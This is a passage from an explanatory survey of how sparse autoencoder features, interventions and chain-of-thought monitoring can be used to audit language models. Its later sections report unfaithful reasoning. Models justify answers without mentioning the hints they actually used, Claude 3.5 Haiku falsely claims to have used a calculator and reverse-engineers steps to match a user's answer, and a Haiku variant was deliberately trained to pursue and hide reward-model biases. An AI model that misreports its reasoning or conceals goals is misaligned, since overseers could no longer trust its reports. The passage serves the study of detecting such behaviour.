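P and Q produce the same record on every prompt, and in both, $x_2$ is perfectly correlated with the output. But removing $x_2$ doesn't change P's output, while it reduces Q's to zero. A third model could compute $3x_1 - 2x_2$, which also gives 1 and 3 on the observed data. Removing $x_2$ from that model raises the output from 3 to 9. So we can't determine either the size or the direction of the effect of removing $x_2$ from the record alone.

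The general argument works the same way. Take a model with output $F(x)$, and choose a direction $\zeta$ in which the observed activations never differ from one another. If $x_0$ is one of the observed activations, then the model

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_0)$$

gives the same output as the original on all the data, because the added term is always zero there. But an intervention that changes the activation by $\Delta$ now has an extra effect of $\zeta \cdot \Delta$, which can be any number if $\Delta$ moves at all along $\zeta$. Every statistic that someone could calculate from the record is the same for both models, whether it is a correlation, a difference between averages or the weights of a probe. None of them can therefore determine the effect of the intervention, unless there is some other reason to rule out models like $F_\zeta$.

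Real features rarely match as perfectly as $x_1$ and $x_2$, but activations have thousands of dimensions, and a set of 11 prompts can differ in at most 10 directions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most 11 and found that a typical steering intervention lay almost entirely outside the observed directions. This is partly because the groups were small, since larger groups would cover more directions.

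### Where predictions from correlation go wrong

Guo and colleagues then looked at how wrong a simple prediction from correlation can be. Their probe is a straight line that relates one feature's presence at the final token to the probability of the model's answer (on a log scale). A steep line predicts that changing the feature will change that probability a lot.

They compared this with a prediction from the model's *gradient*, which lists how much the output would change for a tiny change in each number of the activation. Calculating it takes one backward pass through the model, the same operation that developers use in training. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change and averaging over prompts gives the predicted effect:

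$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta \cdot \nabla F]$$

The theorem splits the gap between the two predictions into exactly three parts. One comes from curvature, because a probe fits a single slope across all prompts, while the model's sensitivity at each prompt may be quite different from that slope. For example, if the output is $x^3$ and the data contain only $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, the line through the data has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both points.

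Another part arises because features vary together. When one feature is stronger in the data, others usually are too, and the probe attributes their combined effect to the first feature, but an intervention changes only that feature. This causes the error in the toy case above. The same error occurs when an intervention changes tokens that the probe doesn't read.

When a feature's strength differs between prompts, multiplying its average strength by the output's average sensitivity to it can misestimate the average effect of removing it. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 on half the prompts and is absent on the rest, and the output depends on it only where it is present, with each unit adding 1. Removing the feature lowers the output by 2 on half the prompts, or by 1 on average. Multiplying the average strength (1) by the average sensitivity (0.5) gives only 0.5.

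### How large the gap is in real models

Guo and colleagues compared the effects of features predicted by a probe with those predicted by the gradient. They tested GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple sums. For features chosen by FDFI, a statistical method for scoring importance, the gradient's prediction was typically 3% to 5% of the probe's. When they picked the features with the steepest probe lines and steered with them slightly, the probe overestimated the effect by a factor of about 130 to 400, while the gradient's prediction was almost exactly right.

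One of Guo and colleagues' examples is the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma 2 9B completes with "Turkish" with 34.9% probability. FDFI had selected 39 features as important for this kind of question. Removing the feature it ranked first raised the probability only to 35.3%. Removing the one it ranked 23rd changed the activations a quarter as much but raised the probability to 40.3%, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that favoured such cases, so it only illustrates the problem.

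In their broader test, they removed features one at a time and checked whether the gradient and the probe had correctly predicted if the answer would become more or less likely. The gradient was right in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%.

The probe did worse than a coin flip because it reads only the final token. If a feature is active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts no change, which counts as wrong. Guo and colleagues tried two fairer probes that average over the whole prompt. These probes no longer missed such features, but they still overestimated the effects, and their predictions had the opposite sign to the gradient's for 16% to 54% of features.

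Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap inside a working truth probe. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true, and trained a probe that could still separate the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. They then ranked SAE features in two ways, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 2 of the top 16 features were on both lists. They removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer switched between "True" and "False":

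| Features removed | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| High on longer versions of both lists | 12.1% |
| Largest actual contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's entire direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something in that direction. But the features closest to it mostly affected the probe's score. They can still help a probe detect lies, since detection doesn't require a feature to cause the lie, but they would explain the lies poorly.

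The weak result for sensitivity is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding, because Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient alone, without multiplying it by how active each feature was. The model's answer may be very sensitive to a feature that is almost never active, and removing a feature when it is inactive has no effect.

The features that did affect the answers seem to have pushed the model towards answering "True", whether or not that was correct, so they were not simply features for lying. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that were high on both lists in a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

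### Few features have one consistent effect

A successful intervention shows what a feature did on one prompt, but the feature may have a different effect on others. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every token in the vocabulary changed each time.

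These changes form a direction $v_i$ for each context $i$, scaled to have length 1. The consistency of a feature's effect over $n$ contexts is the average similarity between pairs of directions:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If removing a feature always shifts the scores in the same way, $C$ is 1. If removing a "France" feature lowers only the score of "Paris" in one context and only the score of "French" in another, the similarity between those two shifts is 0.

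Hoang and colleagues looked at features involved in recalling which country a city is in, and at features that are regularly active when the model copies, looks up or translates something in its prompt. They used three kinds of SAE, including a variant of TopK called Matryoshka Batch TopK:

| Features | SAE | Features with enough data | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | ReLU | 7,715 | 5 |
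| Factual recall | TopK | 1,167 | 14 |
| Factual recall | Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 |
| Tasks set by the prompt | All three | 239 | 3 |

Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the factual features had effects that stayed within a few directions. The method found no clear pattern for most of the others.

The features for copying and similar tasks can affect the model's answers. In one task, the model had to find certain words in the prompt and give the label that went with them. Removing nine of these features together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. Hoang and colleagues suggest that a feature's effects vary because doing the same job in different prompts can require promoting different tokens. For example, a feature that helps the model copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car"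 in another.

The study covers one layer of one small model, and requiring a single direction across the whole vocabulary is a demanding standard. A feature could fail to meet it and still have an effect that a person would describe in the same words each time. Even so, someone who has shown that a feature caused one suspicious answer should test it again before concluding that it caused the next one.

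### Testing causes in the model itself

Guo and colleagues' theorem is about what can be established from the record alone. Anyone with access to the model can also calculate gradients and intervene, as Anthropic's researchers did for the Dallas prompt. In the toy case, removing $x_2$ once is enough to tell P from Q. An operator who wants to investigate causes later should therefore keep the prompts and a working copy of the model, because a log of active features won't be enough.

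Gradients are also a practical way to choose which features to test. Guo and colleagues checked whether each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the largest effect under steering, across 28 combinations of model and task. With small steering changes, the gradient picked the right feature in all 28, FDFI in 4, and the slope of the probe's line in 2. Random choice would be right in about 3.

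But a gradient describes only small changes, and the rest of the model may respond differently to larger ones. When Guo and colleagues steered features by five times their highest observed strength, the gradient picked the right feature in only 5 of the 28 combinations. The gradient can also fail when several features change at once. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, they tried removing two different sets of ten features. The gradient predicted that "Italian" would become more likely, but it became less likely in both cases.

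Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared gradient estimates with the real effect of swapping in a component's activation from a slightly different prompt. They tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly looking at attention heads and neurons. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4.

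Most of the error came from how later parts of the model responded. It can be partly corrected with a second term:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $M$ is the output, $a$ is the original activation, $\delta$ is the change, and $H$ describes how the gradient changes along the way. Calculating the correction takes about three times as much computation as the gradient alone. When Zhang and Wang applied it in five small steps to Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from 20% to 4% on a name-tracking task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. On another model, a single step more than doubled the error. The correction is most useful for choosing which parts to test with a real intervention.

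Real interventions can also mislead, because a model may have a backup. Suppose the output is the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and both are 3. Removing either one leaves the output at 3, so someone who tests them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. Removing both reduces the output to 0. Researchers can look for backups by removing features in groups, but there are far too many groups to try them all. With 300 active features on a token, there are 44,850 pairs, before counting any larger groups.

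An intervention may also put the model into a state that never occurs naturally. In the toy case, the test that separates P from Q sets $x_1$ to 3 and $x_2$ to 0, a combination absent from the data. A trained model may behave oddly in such a state for reasons unrelated to its original answer. The risk is greater with strong steering, such as holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural strength, than with removing a moderately active feature.

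Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" every time, and that removing the features high on both lists took away only 5.7% of the activation's size on average. Removing the features closest to the probe's direction took away more, 13.9%, yet switched fewer answers, so the amount removed does not by itself explain the switches. These checks make it unlikely that the intervention simply broke the model, though the model could still have reached its new answer in a way it never normally uses.

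## How much of the computation do features miss or mislabel?

Interventions can test only the features that an SAE has found. If the model uses a concept that has no feature, the feature activations won't show it. And if a feature is mislabeled, even a successful intervention can support a false explanation of what the model did. These problems are probably one reason Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they traced.

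### Reconstruction error

Researchers can measure the effect of reconstruction error without relying on any labels. They replace a model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, let the later layers run as usual, and compare the output with the original. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, did this at eight layers of Llama 3 8B, using SAEs with 131,072 features. Five of the eight are shown here:

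| Layer (of 32) | Same most likely next token | Loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | under 1% | 15.7 |
| 12 | 15% | 12.1 |
| 20 | 36% | 8.7 |
| 28 | 50% | 7.8 |
| 30 | 67% | 6.2 |

The unaltered model's loss was 5.3 bits, and guessing at random among all tokens would give 17.0, so the reconstruction at layer 4 left the model hardly better than chance. One test prompt said that no musician is completely silent on stage, and ended by saying that Mira, a violinist, is therefore "not completely". The unaltered model correctly continued with "silent". With the reconstruction at layer 12 it continued with an exclamation mark, and with the reconstruction at layer 24 it continued with "silent" again.

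Errors from early layers pass through more layers, but that only partly explains why they end up larger. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the activations just one or two layers later, the errors from early layers were already larger, and they kept growing. Errors from the last few layers stayed small.

These figures may overstate the damage because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the strongest features on each token (64 in the main tests), regardless of the rule the SAE had used in training. The pattern also isn't universal, since the results for GPT-2 Small varied much less from layer to layer.

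Some of the error may come from how an SAE reads features out of an activation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, compares two ways to do this. A single linear map needs a space whose width grows almost with the square of the number of active features. A search for the sparsest solution is slower, but the width it needs grows only in proportion to that number. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a threshold, which makes it fast but probably puts its width requirement closer to that of the single linear map.

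### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often splits one concept into several features, as with the eleven San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet. This does little harm if each piece has a clear meaning and an auditor knows to look at all of them. But some splits are arbitrary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature of Gemma 2 9B that is active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activates a separate feature. Anyone who used the first feature to find words starting with "sta" would miss "state", one of the most common.

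*Feature absorption* occurs when a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. The SAE's penalty on active features encourages this. Suppose that on the word "state", an activation contains "starts with sta" and "state" at strength 1 each, in perpendicular directions of length 1. If the SAE uses a separate feature for each, the penalty is 2λ. But "state" always starts with "sta", so the SAE can give its "state" feature a direction that is the sum of the two. This sum has length √2, so using that feature alone reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ, with an equally accurate reconstruction. The general feature then stays at zero on "state", even though the model still represents that the word starts with "sta".

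In the study by Kim and colleagues, three experts identified between 18 and 57 of an SAE's 16,384 features as parts of arbitrary splits. This is probably an undercount, because they compared only features with fairly similar directions, and each expert missed more than half of the arbitrary splits in a set of features that one of the researchers later checked more slowly. Such splits are hard to spot because each feature looks fine on its own, as the correctly labeled "state" feature did.

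### Different features from the same data

SAE training starts from random numbers, and different starting points can lead to different features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the known faults of SAEs, citing *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). A suspicious feature in one SAE may therefore have no close match in another.

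This can happen because very different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data with known features to show that a good reconstruction score alone doesn't establish that an SAE has found the true features. They built the data from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same number of features. When all the directions were equally common, a popular type of SAE called BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The plain TopK design matched 99.9% of them, so the failure isn't inevitable.

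### Rare and missing concepts

Training minimizes the average error over a large body of text, so a concept affects the loss in proportion to how often it comes up. In a second test, Korznikov and colleagues made the most common features active in about 1 sample in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000, which gave the most common about 20,000 times as much influence on the loss as the rarest. All four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

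The test was artificial in ways that could make it harder or easier than the same task on a real model. It had one active feature for every five dimensions, a higher ratio than in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model. But its features were independent of each other, and the researchers argue that the correlations between features in real models would make the task harder.

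A concept that never appears in an SAE's training data has no effect on the loss, so training doesn't push the SAE to form a feature for it. When the model later uses that concept, the concept may end up in the reconstruction error or appear as weak activity in unrelated features. SAEs do sometimes generalize beyond their training data. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to photographs even though its SAE was trained only on text. But auditors are often looking for behaviour that is rare in ordinary web text, and SAEs are likely to be weakest on such behaviour.

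### Inactive features

A record of feature activations usually leaves out features at zero, which is nearly all of them. Most of these are unimportant, but sometimes a feature being off explains what the model did, as when Haiku makes up an answer because a "can't answer" feature is off.

Ablation can't reveal that a model's answer depended on a feature being inactive, and neither can multiplying the feature's activation by the gradient, because the activation is already zero. Researchers have to turn the feature on and see whether the answer changes, but they can't do this for millions of features. A sensible shortcut is to find a similar prompt on which the model behaved properly and look for features that were active only there.

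A zero activation may also be misleading because the feature depends on wording. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seemed to respond to reasoning. They had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite texts to keep the reasoning but change the vocabulary and style. For each of the 248 features tested this way, some rewrites brought the activation below 5% of its maximum.

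### Readable features from random directions

In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied SAEs to transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and still got interpretable features. Even a random network passes on information about the words in its input, so a feature can follow a particular group of words without reflecting anything the network has learned. Many studies treat an interpretable feature as evidence that an SAE has found something real in the model, and this result casts doubt on that inference.

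Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE rather than the model. They compared ordinary SAEs with three controls on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B. The first control had random, fixed feature directions in the decoder. The second kept those directions close to their random starting values. The third had a random, fixed encoder, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder.

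The control with directions close to random did almost as well as a fully trained SAE. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well a language model could describe its features, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting topics and sentiment with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan without changing its language. It explained 79% of the variance, against 85%.

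But the "close to random" directions could still change a lot during training, because they only needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. A direction that just meets this rule can have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was also trained. Stricter controls did worse. The SAE accounted for only 58% of the variance when its random directions were fully fixed, and about 30% of features still got a description score above 0.7 when the encoder was random and fixed.

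The results therefore show that the usual tests can't distinguish a good set of features from a much poorer one, not that trained SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest using the controls as a minimum standard that any new SAE design should clearly beat.

### How labels are scored and how they fail

Kim and colleagues used three common scores to check labels written by language models. A *detection score* measures how well a model can use the label to pick out the texts that activate the feature. A *fuzz score* measures how well the model can tell whether the right words are highlighted in those texts. An *embedding score* measures whether the label is closer in meaning to the activating texts than to others. Random guessing gives 0.5 on each.

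In November 2026, Kim and colleagues presented DECODE, a visual tool that helps people check such labels. It shows the texts that activate each feature, along with labels from three language models. Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features from the SAE for Gemma 2 9B. They sorted them into features with good labels, features whose labels missed a pattern in wording or context, and "noisy" features with no coherent pattern. A classifier trained on each expert's choices then sorted the remaining features.

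By this method, 45% to 51% of features had good labels and 43% to 46% were noisy. A better labelling model wouldn't help with noisy features, because the fault is in the SAE. The experts agreed much less on how many labels missed a pattern in wording, with totals of 70, 820 and 1,187.

One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, then made reference labels for the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted by hand. The table shows how well other methods matched them, on a scale where 1 is perfect and every category counts equally:

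| Method | Match with the reference |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's choices | 0.37–0.41 |
| One expert, hand-sorted features only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert, classifier's choices only | 0.23–0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The automatic scoring passed 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The pass mark was an average score of only 0.35, below the level of guessing, so a stricter one might have rejected more of them. The experts did better when they looked at a feature themselves. Combining the three helped mainly because at least one of them had looked at every feature in the reference set, and voting added little. The overall percentages are also uncertain because the classifier, which sorted over 99% of the features, had weak results.

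Labelling methods also disagree with each other. *SAEVerbalizer* compared its labels with Neuronpedia labels that had passed a quality filter. For the largest model tested, the two sets of labels agreed on about 52% to 56% of features at an early layer and about 25% at a late one. Neuronpedia's labels aren't a ground truth, so the disagreements don't show which method is wrong.

### Do "reasoning features" track reasoning?

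Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing texts that contain step-by-step reasoning with ordinary texts and picking the features whose activations differ most. But reasoning texts also often contain words such as "wait" and "therefore", so this method would also pick a feature that detects only those words.

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why SAEs may favour such words. Suppose an activation has two parts of equal size. One is a cue, such as "wait", that always lies in the same direction. The other is the reasoning itself, which varies from text to text and is spread over many directions:

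$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $g$ is a random mix of $k-1$ other directions. If all the directions are perpendicular and the SAE has a feature for each, the penalty $\lambda$ lowers every feature's strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 reasoning directions, the cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8. The reasoning directions have typical strengths of 0.1, so most of them are set to zero. By the theorem in the paper, less than 6% of the reasoning part's squared length survives on average, compared with 64% of the cue's.

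Real SAEs are more complicated than this, so Ma and colleagues also ran experiments. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They then took ordinary text and inserted a few of the words or phrases that activate each feature most strongly. This noticeably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects and uses the insertion method that worked best for each feature. In the combinations reported in most detail, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of features.

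For 248 of the features that didn't respond to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a hypothesis about what each feature detected. It also wrote counterexamples, which included texts that contained no reasoning but strongly activated the feature, and rewrites that stopped it from activating. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook. None of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature.

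That standard was strict, since a feature failed if a capable model could find counterexamples to its label within ten rounds. A feature with some exceptions could still be useful for finding transcripts to read. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning might be spread over many features, which their tests of single features would miss. But the results are a good reason to doubt a label such as "logical deduction" if nobody has looked for counterexamples.

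### Certifying an SAE

In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal proposed a formal test of whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's behaviour to be trusted. They first run the SAE on a set of calibration texts and collect every feature that appears among the strongest on any token. They then build a copy of the model that uses the SAE's reconstructions and only the features in this pool. With high probability, the original model's expected loss $R(M)$ on new text satisfies

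$$R(M) \le \hat{R} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\,\hat{\eta} + \text{sampling allowance}$$

$\hat{R}$ is the copy's measured loss, $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average difference in loss that reconstruction causes, and $\hat{\eta}$ is the share of test inputs that need a feature outside the pool. $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal keep $\Delta$ finite by mixing each prediction half and half with a random guess, so their losses are not comparable with ordinary ones.

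At layer 30 the terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05, and the allowance for a test on 10,000 short texts is 0.75. These add up to a bound of about 7.9 bits, below the 17.0 that random guessing would score, so the SAE passes. At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the first three terms alone add up to more than 17.0, so no amount of test data would be enough. The later layers tested could all pass, as could the SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. More calibration text also helped. With 280,000 tokens, about a quarter of the test inputs for Llama needed a feature outside the pool, but with 2.24 million tokens only 0.3% did.

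The standard for passing is low. The bound counts the damage from reconstruction twice, once in the copy's loss and once in the difference between the copy and the model. Llama's own loss is 5.3 bits, so an SAE can pass with damage of up to about 5.8 bits, which would more than double the loss. The SAE at layer 20 passes even though the copy agrees with the model on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. For oversight, the separate measurements are more useful than the certificate.

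The guarantee also assumes that new texts come from the same source as the test texts, so it doesn't cover unusual or hostile prompts. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that it applies only to the model's predictions, not to whether individual features are labeled correctly or cause anything.

### Are neurons readable after all?

Many of these problems come from using a second network to interpret the first. If ordinary neurons were readable, researchers could avoid both reconstruction error and dictionaries that vary between training runs. In October 2026, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly readable. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it.

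The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two have in common. Cammarata also retrained the model with standard improvements to its design, keeping the size and training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original model's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. Smaller versions had neurons that responded to broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, but not neurons that combined unrelated things.

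Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to neurons that expand to detect related things. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main role, 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds, especially for weak activations.

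If a model spreads a concept over many neurons, each neuron may respond to it only weakly, so an audit of strong activations could miss it. In a follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from a newer Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. This small average increase could still hide the loss of a rare computation that matters for safety. A judging model could also use their neuron descriptions to tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy, though random texts make this a fairly easy test. They concede that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

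According to the same news report, which draws on *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's claim. Hilton's objection is partly about a different question, because someone could know what each neuron responds to and still not understand how billions of connections produce an answer.

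Part of Cammarata's case is widely accepted. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, describes superposition in language models as a hypothesis and notes that neurons can have several jobs without it. But if superposition does occur among a layer's neurons, many of them should respond to unrelated things, so an audit that found very few such neurons would be evidence against superposition there. The audit would be weaker evidence about the residual stream, which isn't a layer of neurons but is where many SAEs operate. Arora and colleagues have already shown that tracing with neurons can work in practice, whether or not superposition occurs.

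### False alarms and false reassurance

Most false alarms come from features that are active for a reason other than the one in their label. For example, a noisy feature can have a precise-sounding label that fits only some of its activations. A correctly labeled feature can also cause a false alarm if it has no effect on the answer.

A record of feature activations can falsely reassure an auditor by leaving things out. It can miss concepts in the reconstruction error, rare concepts that have no feature, and exceptions where a general feature stays off because a more specific one has absorbed the case. A feature can also stay off because the model's wording is unusual. Auditors are less likely to notice these omissions because nothing in the record prompts a second look. Differences between training runs can cause either kind of error.

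Some remedies have measurably helped. Checking labels by hand matched the reference far better than automatic scores did, and writing counterexamples revealed faults in labels that had seemed sound. In the artificial tests, TopK recovered many more true features than the alternatives. For Llama 3 8B, using a late layer greatly reduced the damage from reconstruction, although a late layer may reveal less about how the model reached its answer.

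Training an SAE on text that contains the concepts it is missing doesn't always fix the problem. Ma and colleagues ran their counterexample test on 40 features from one SAE that had been trained partly on reasoning text, for a model built to reason, and none of them passed.

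## Can features reveal reasons that the model does not state?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is much easier to read than a record of active features, but it isn't always *faithful*, meaning that it doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer. If it were always faithful, few people would use features to look for a model's reasons, because feature labels are noisy and some concepts have no feature.

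### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's attention layers can carry information from the question to the answer without the model writing about it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, collects examples. In one experiment, researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right option was always in the same place, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by up to 36%, and they wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

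In another experiment, the prompt included an answer, such as "the answer is C". Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Models also correct mistakes silently. For example, a model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 and later use the correct value, 13.

Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't reliably reveal the method it used. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some of its features roughly add "something near 36" and "something near 60", while others do more exact arithmetic. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku describes the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

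Overseers may not need complete faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes, a monitor needs to be able to tell what a model is doing or will do, such as whether it will cause harm. A chain of thought can leave out a lot and still include a plan to cheat. In the paper's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only the model's actions, and longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. But someone who reads only the chain of thought can't tell what is missing from it. Activations are a useful second source because the model computes them whether or not it writes anything down.

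### Computed, guessed and worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to check Haiku's written working on three short maths problems. In the first, Haiku had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the square root is 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this from the square root of 64, so that step was faithful.

The second problem replaced the square root with cos(23423), which Haiku can't work out without a calculator. Haiku didn't have one, but it wrote down a value and claimed to have used one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation that could have produced the value, so Haiku was apparently guessing.

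In the third, the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine is 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. In the graph, the 0.8 depended on the user's 4 and on the multiplication by 5 that was still to come. Haiku had in effect divided 4 by 5 to find the cosine it needed, then presented the steps in the opposite order. (The real cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.)

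Anyone can test this explanation without looking inside the model. If Haiku works backwards from the hint, a hint of 3 should lead it to a cosine of about 0.6. When Lindsey and colleagues varied the hint, the cosine Haiku wrote changed to fit. This is good evidence for the third case, but an overseer would have to suspect the hint before thinking of the test. The evidence for guessing is weaker, because a graph can miss a calculation that the model did perform.

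### Moving features between runs

Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried to test faithfulness over many problems, using the small models Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. They gave each model school maths problems in two forms. One had three worked examples before the question, to prompt step-by-step reasoning, and the other had only the question. They then copied some of the features on the last token of the first prompt into the run on the second, and measured the effect on the correct answer:

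$$\Delta = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{plain}}(\text{answer})$$

In one setting with the larger model, copying just two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 3.2, making that answer about 25 times as likely. In the smaller model, copying features did not reliably help and often did harm. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful in models that are large enough.

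The experiment gives little support to that conclusion. The copied features come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. They show that the worked examples left useful information in the activations, but the experiment does not compare the model's written steps with how it reached its answer.

It is also unclear what copying a feature between runs means, because Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, and feature 12 in one SAE needn't have anything to do with feature 12 in another. This could be why randomly chosen features often worked better than the ones that differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues instead think that the useful information is spread over many moderately active features.

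### A model with a hidden goal

Nobody knows for sure what unstated reasons an ordinary model has. Anthropic researchers therefore built a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a secret goal, to check whether an auditor could find it. The goal concerns *reward models*, which score another model's answers during training.

The researchers first trained Haiku on documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. According to the paper, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor, for example. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. The resulting model has dozens of odd habits, all motivated by doing whatever it believes a reward model would score highly.

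In this version of Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases of reward models. It was active in all 100 dialogues they tested, but in only 1 of the same texts when they removed the dialogue formatting. So the model represented the biases whenever it was playing the assistant, not only when they were relevant, even though it had learned to conceal them.

This is probably the clearest case of a feature that reveals something a model won't state. But a feature that is active in every dialogue can't by itself explain why the model put chocolate in one recipe. Lindsey and colleagues also knew about the hidden goal, whereas a real auditor would have to notice this feature among hundreds of others.

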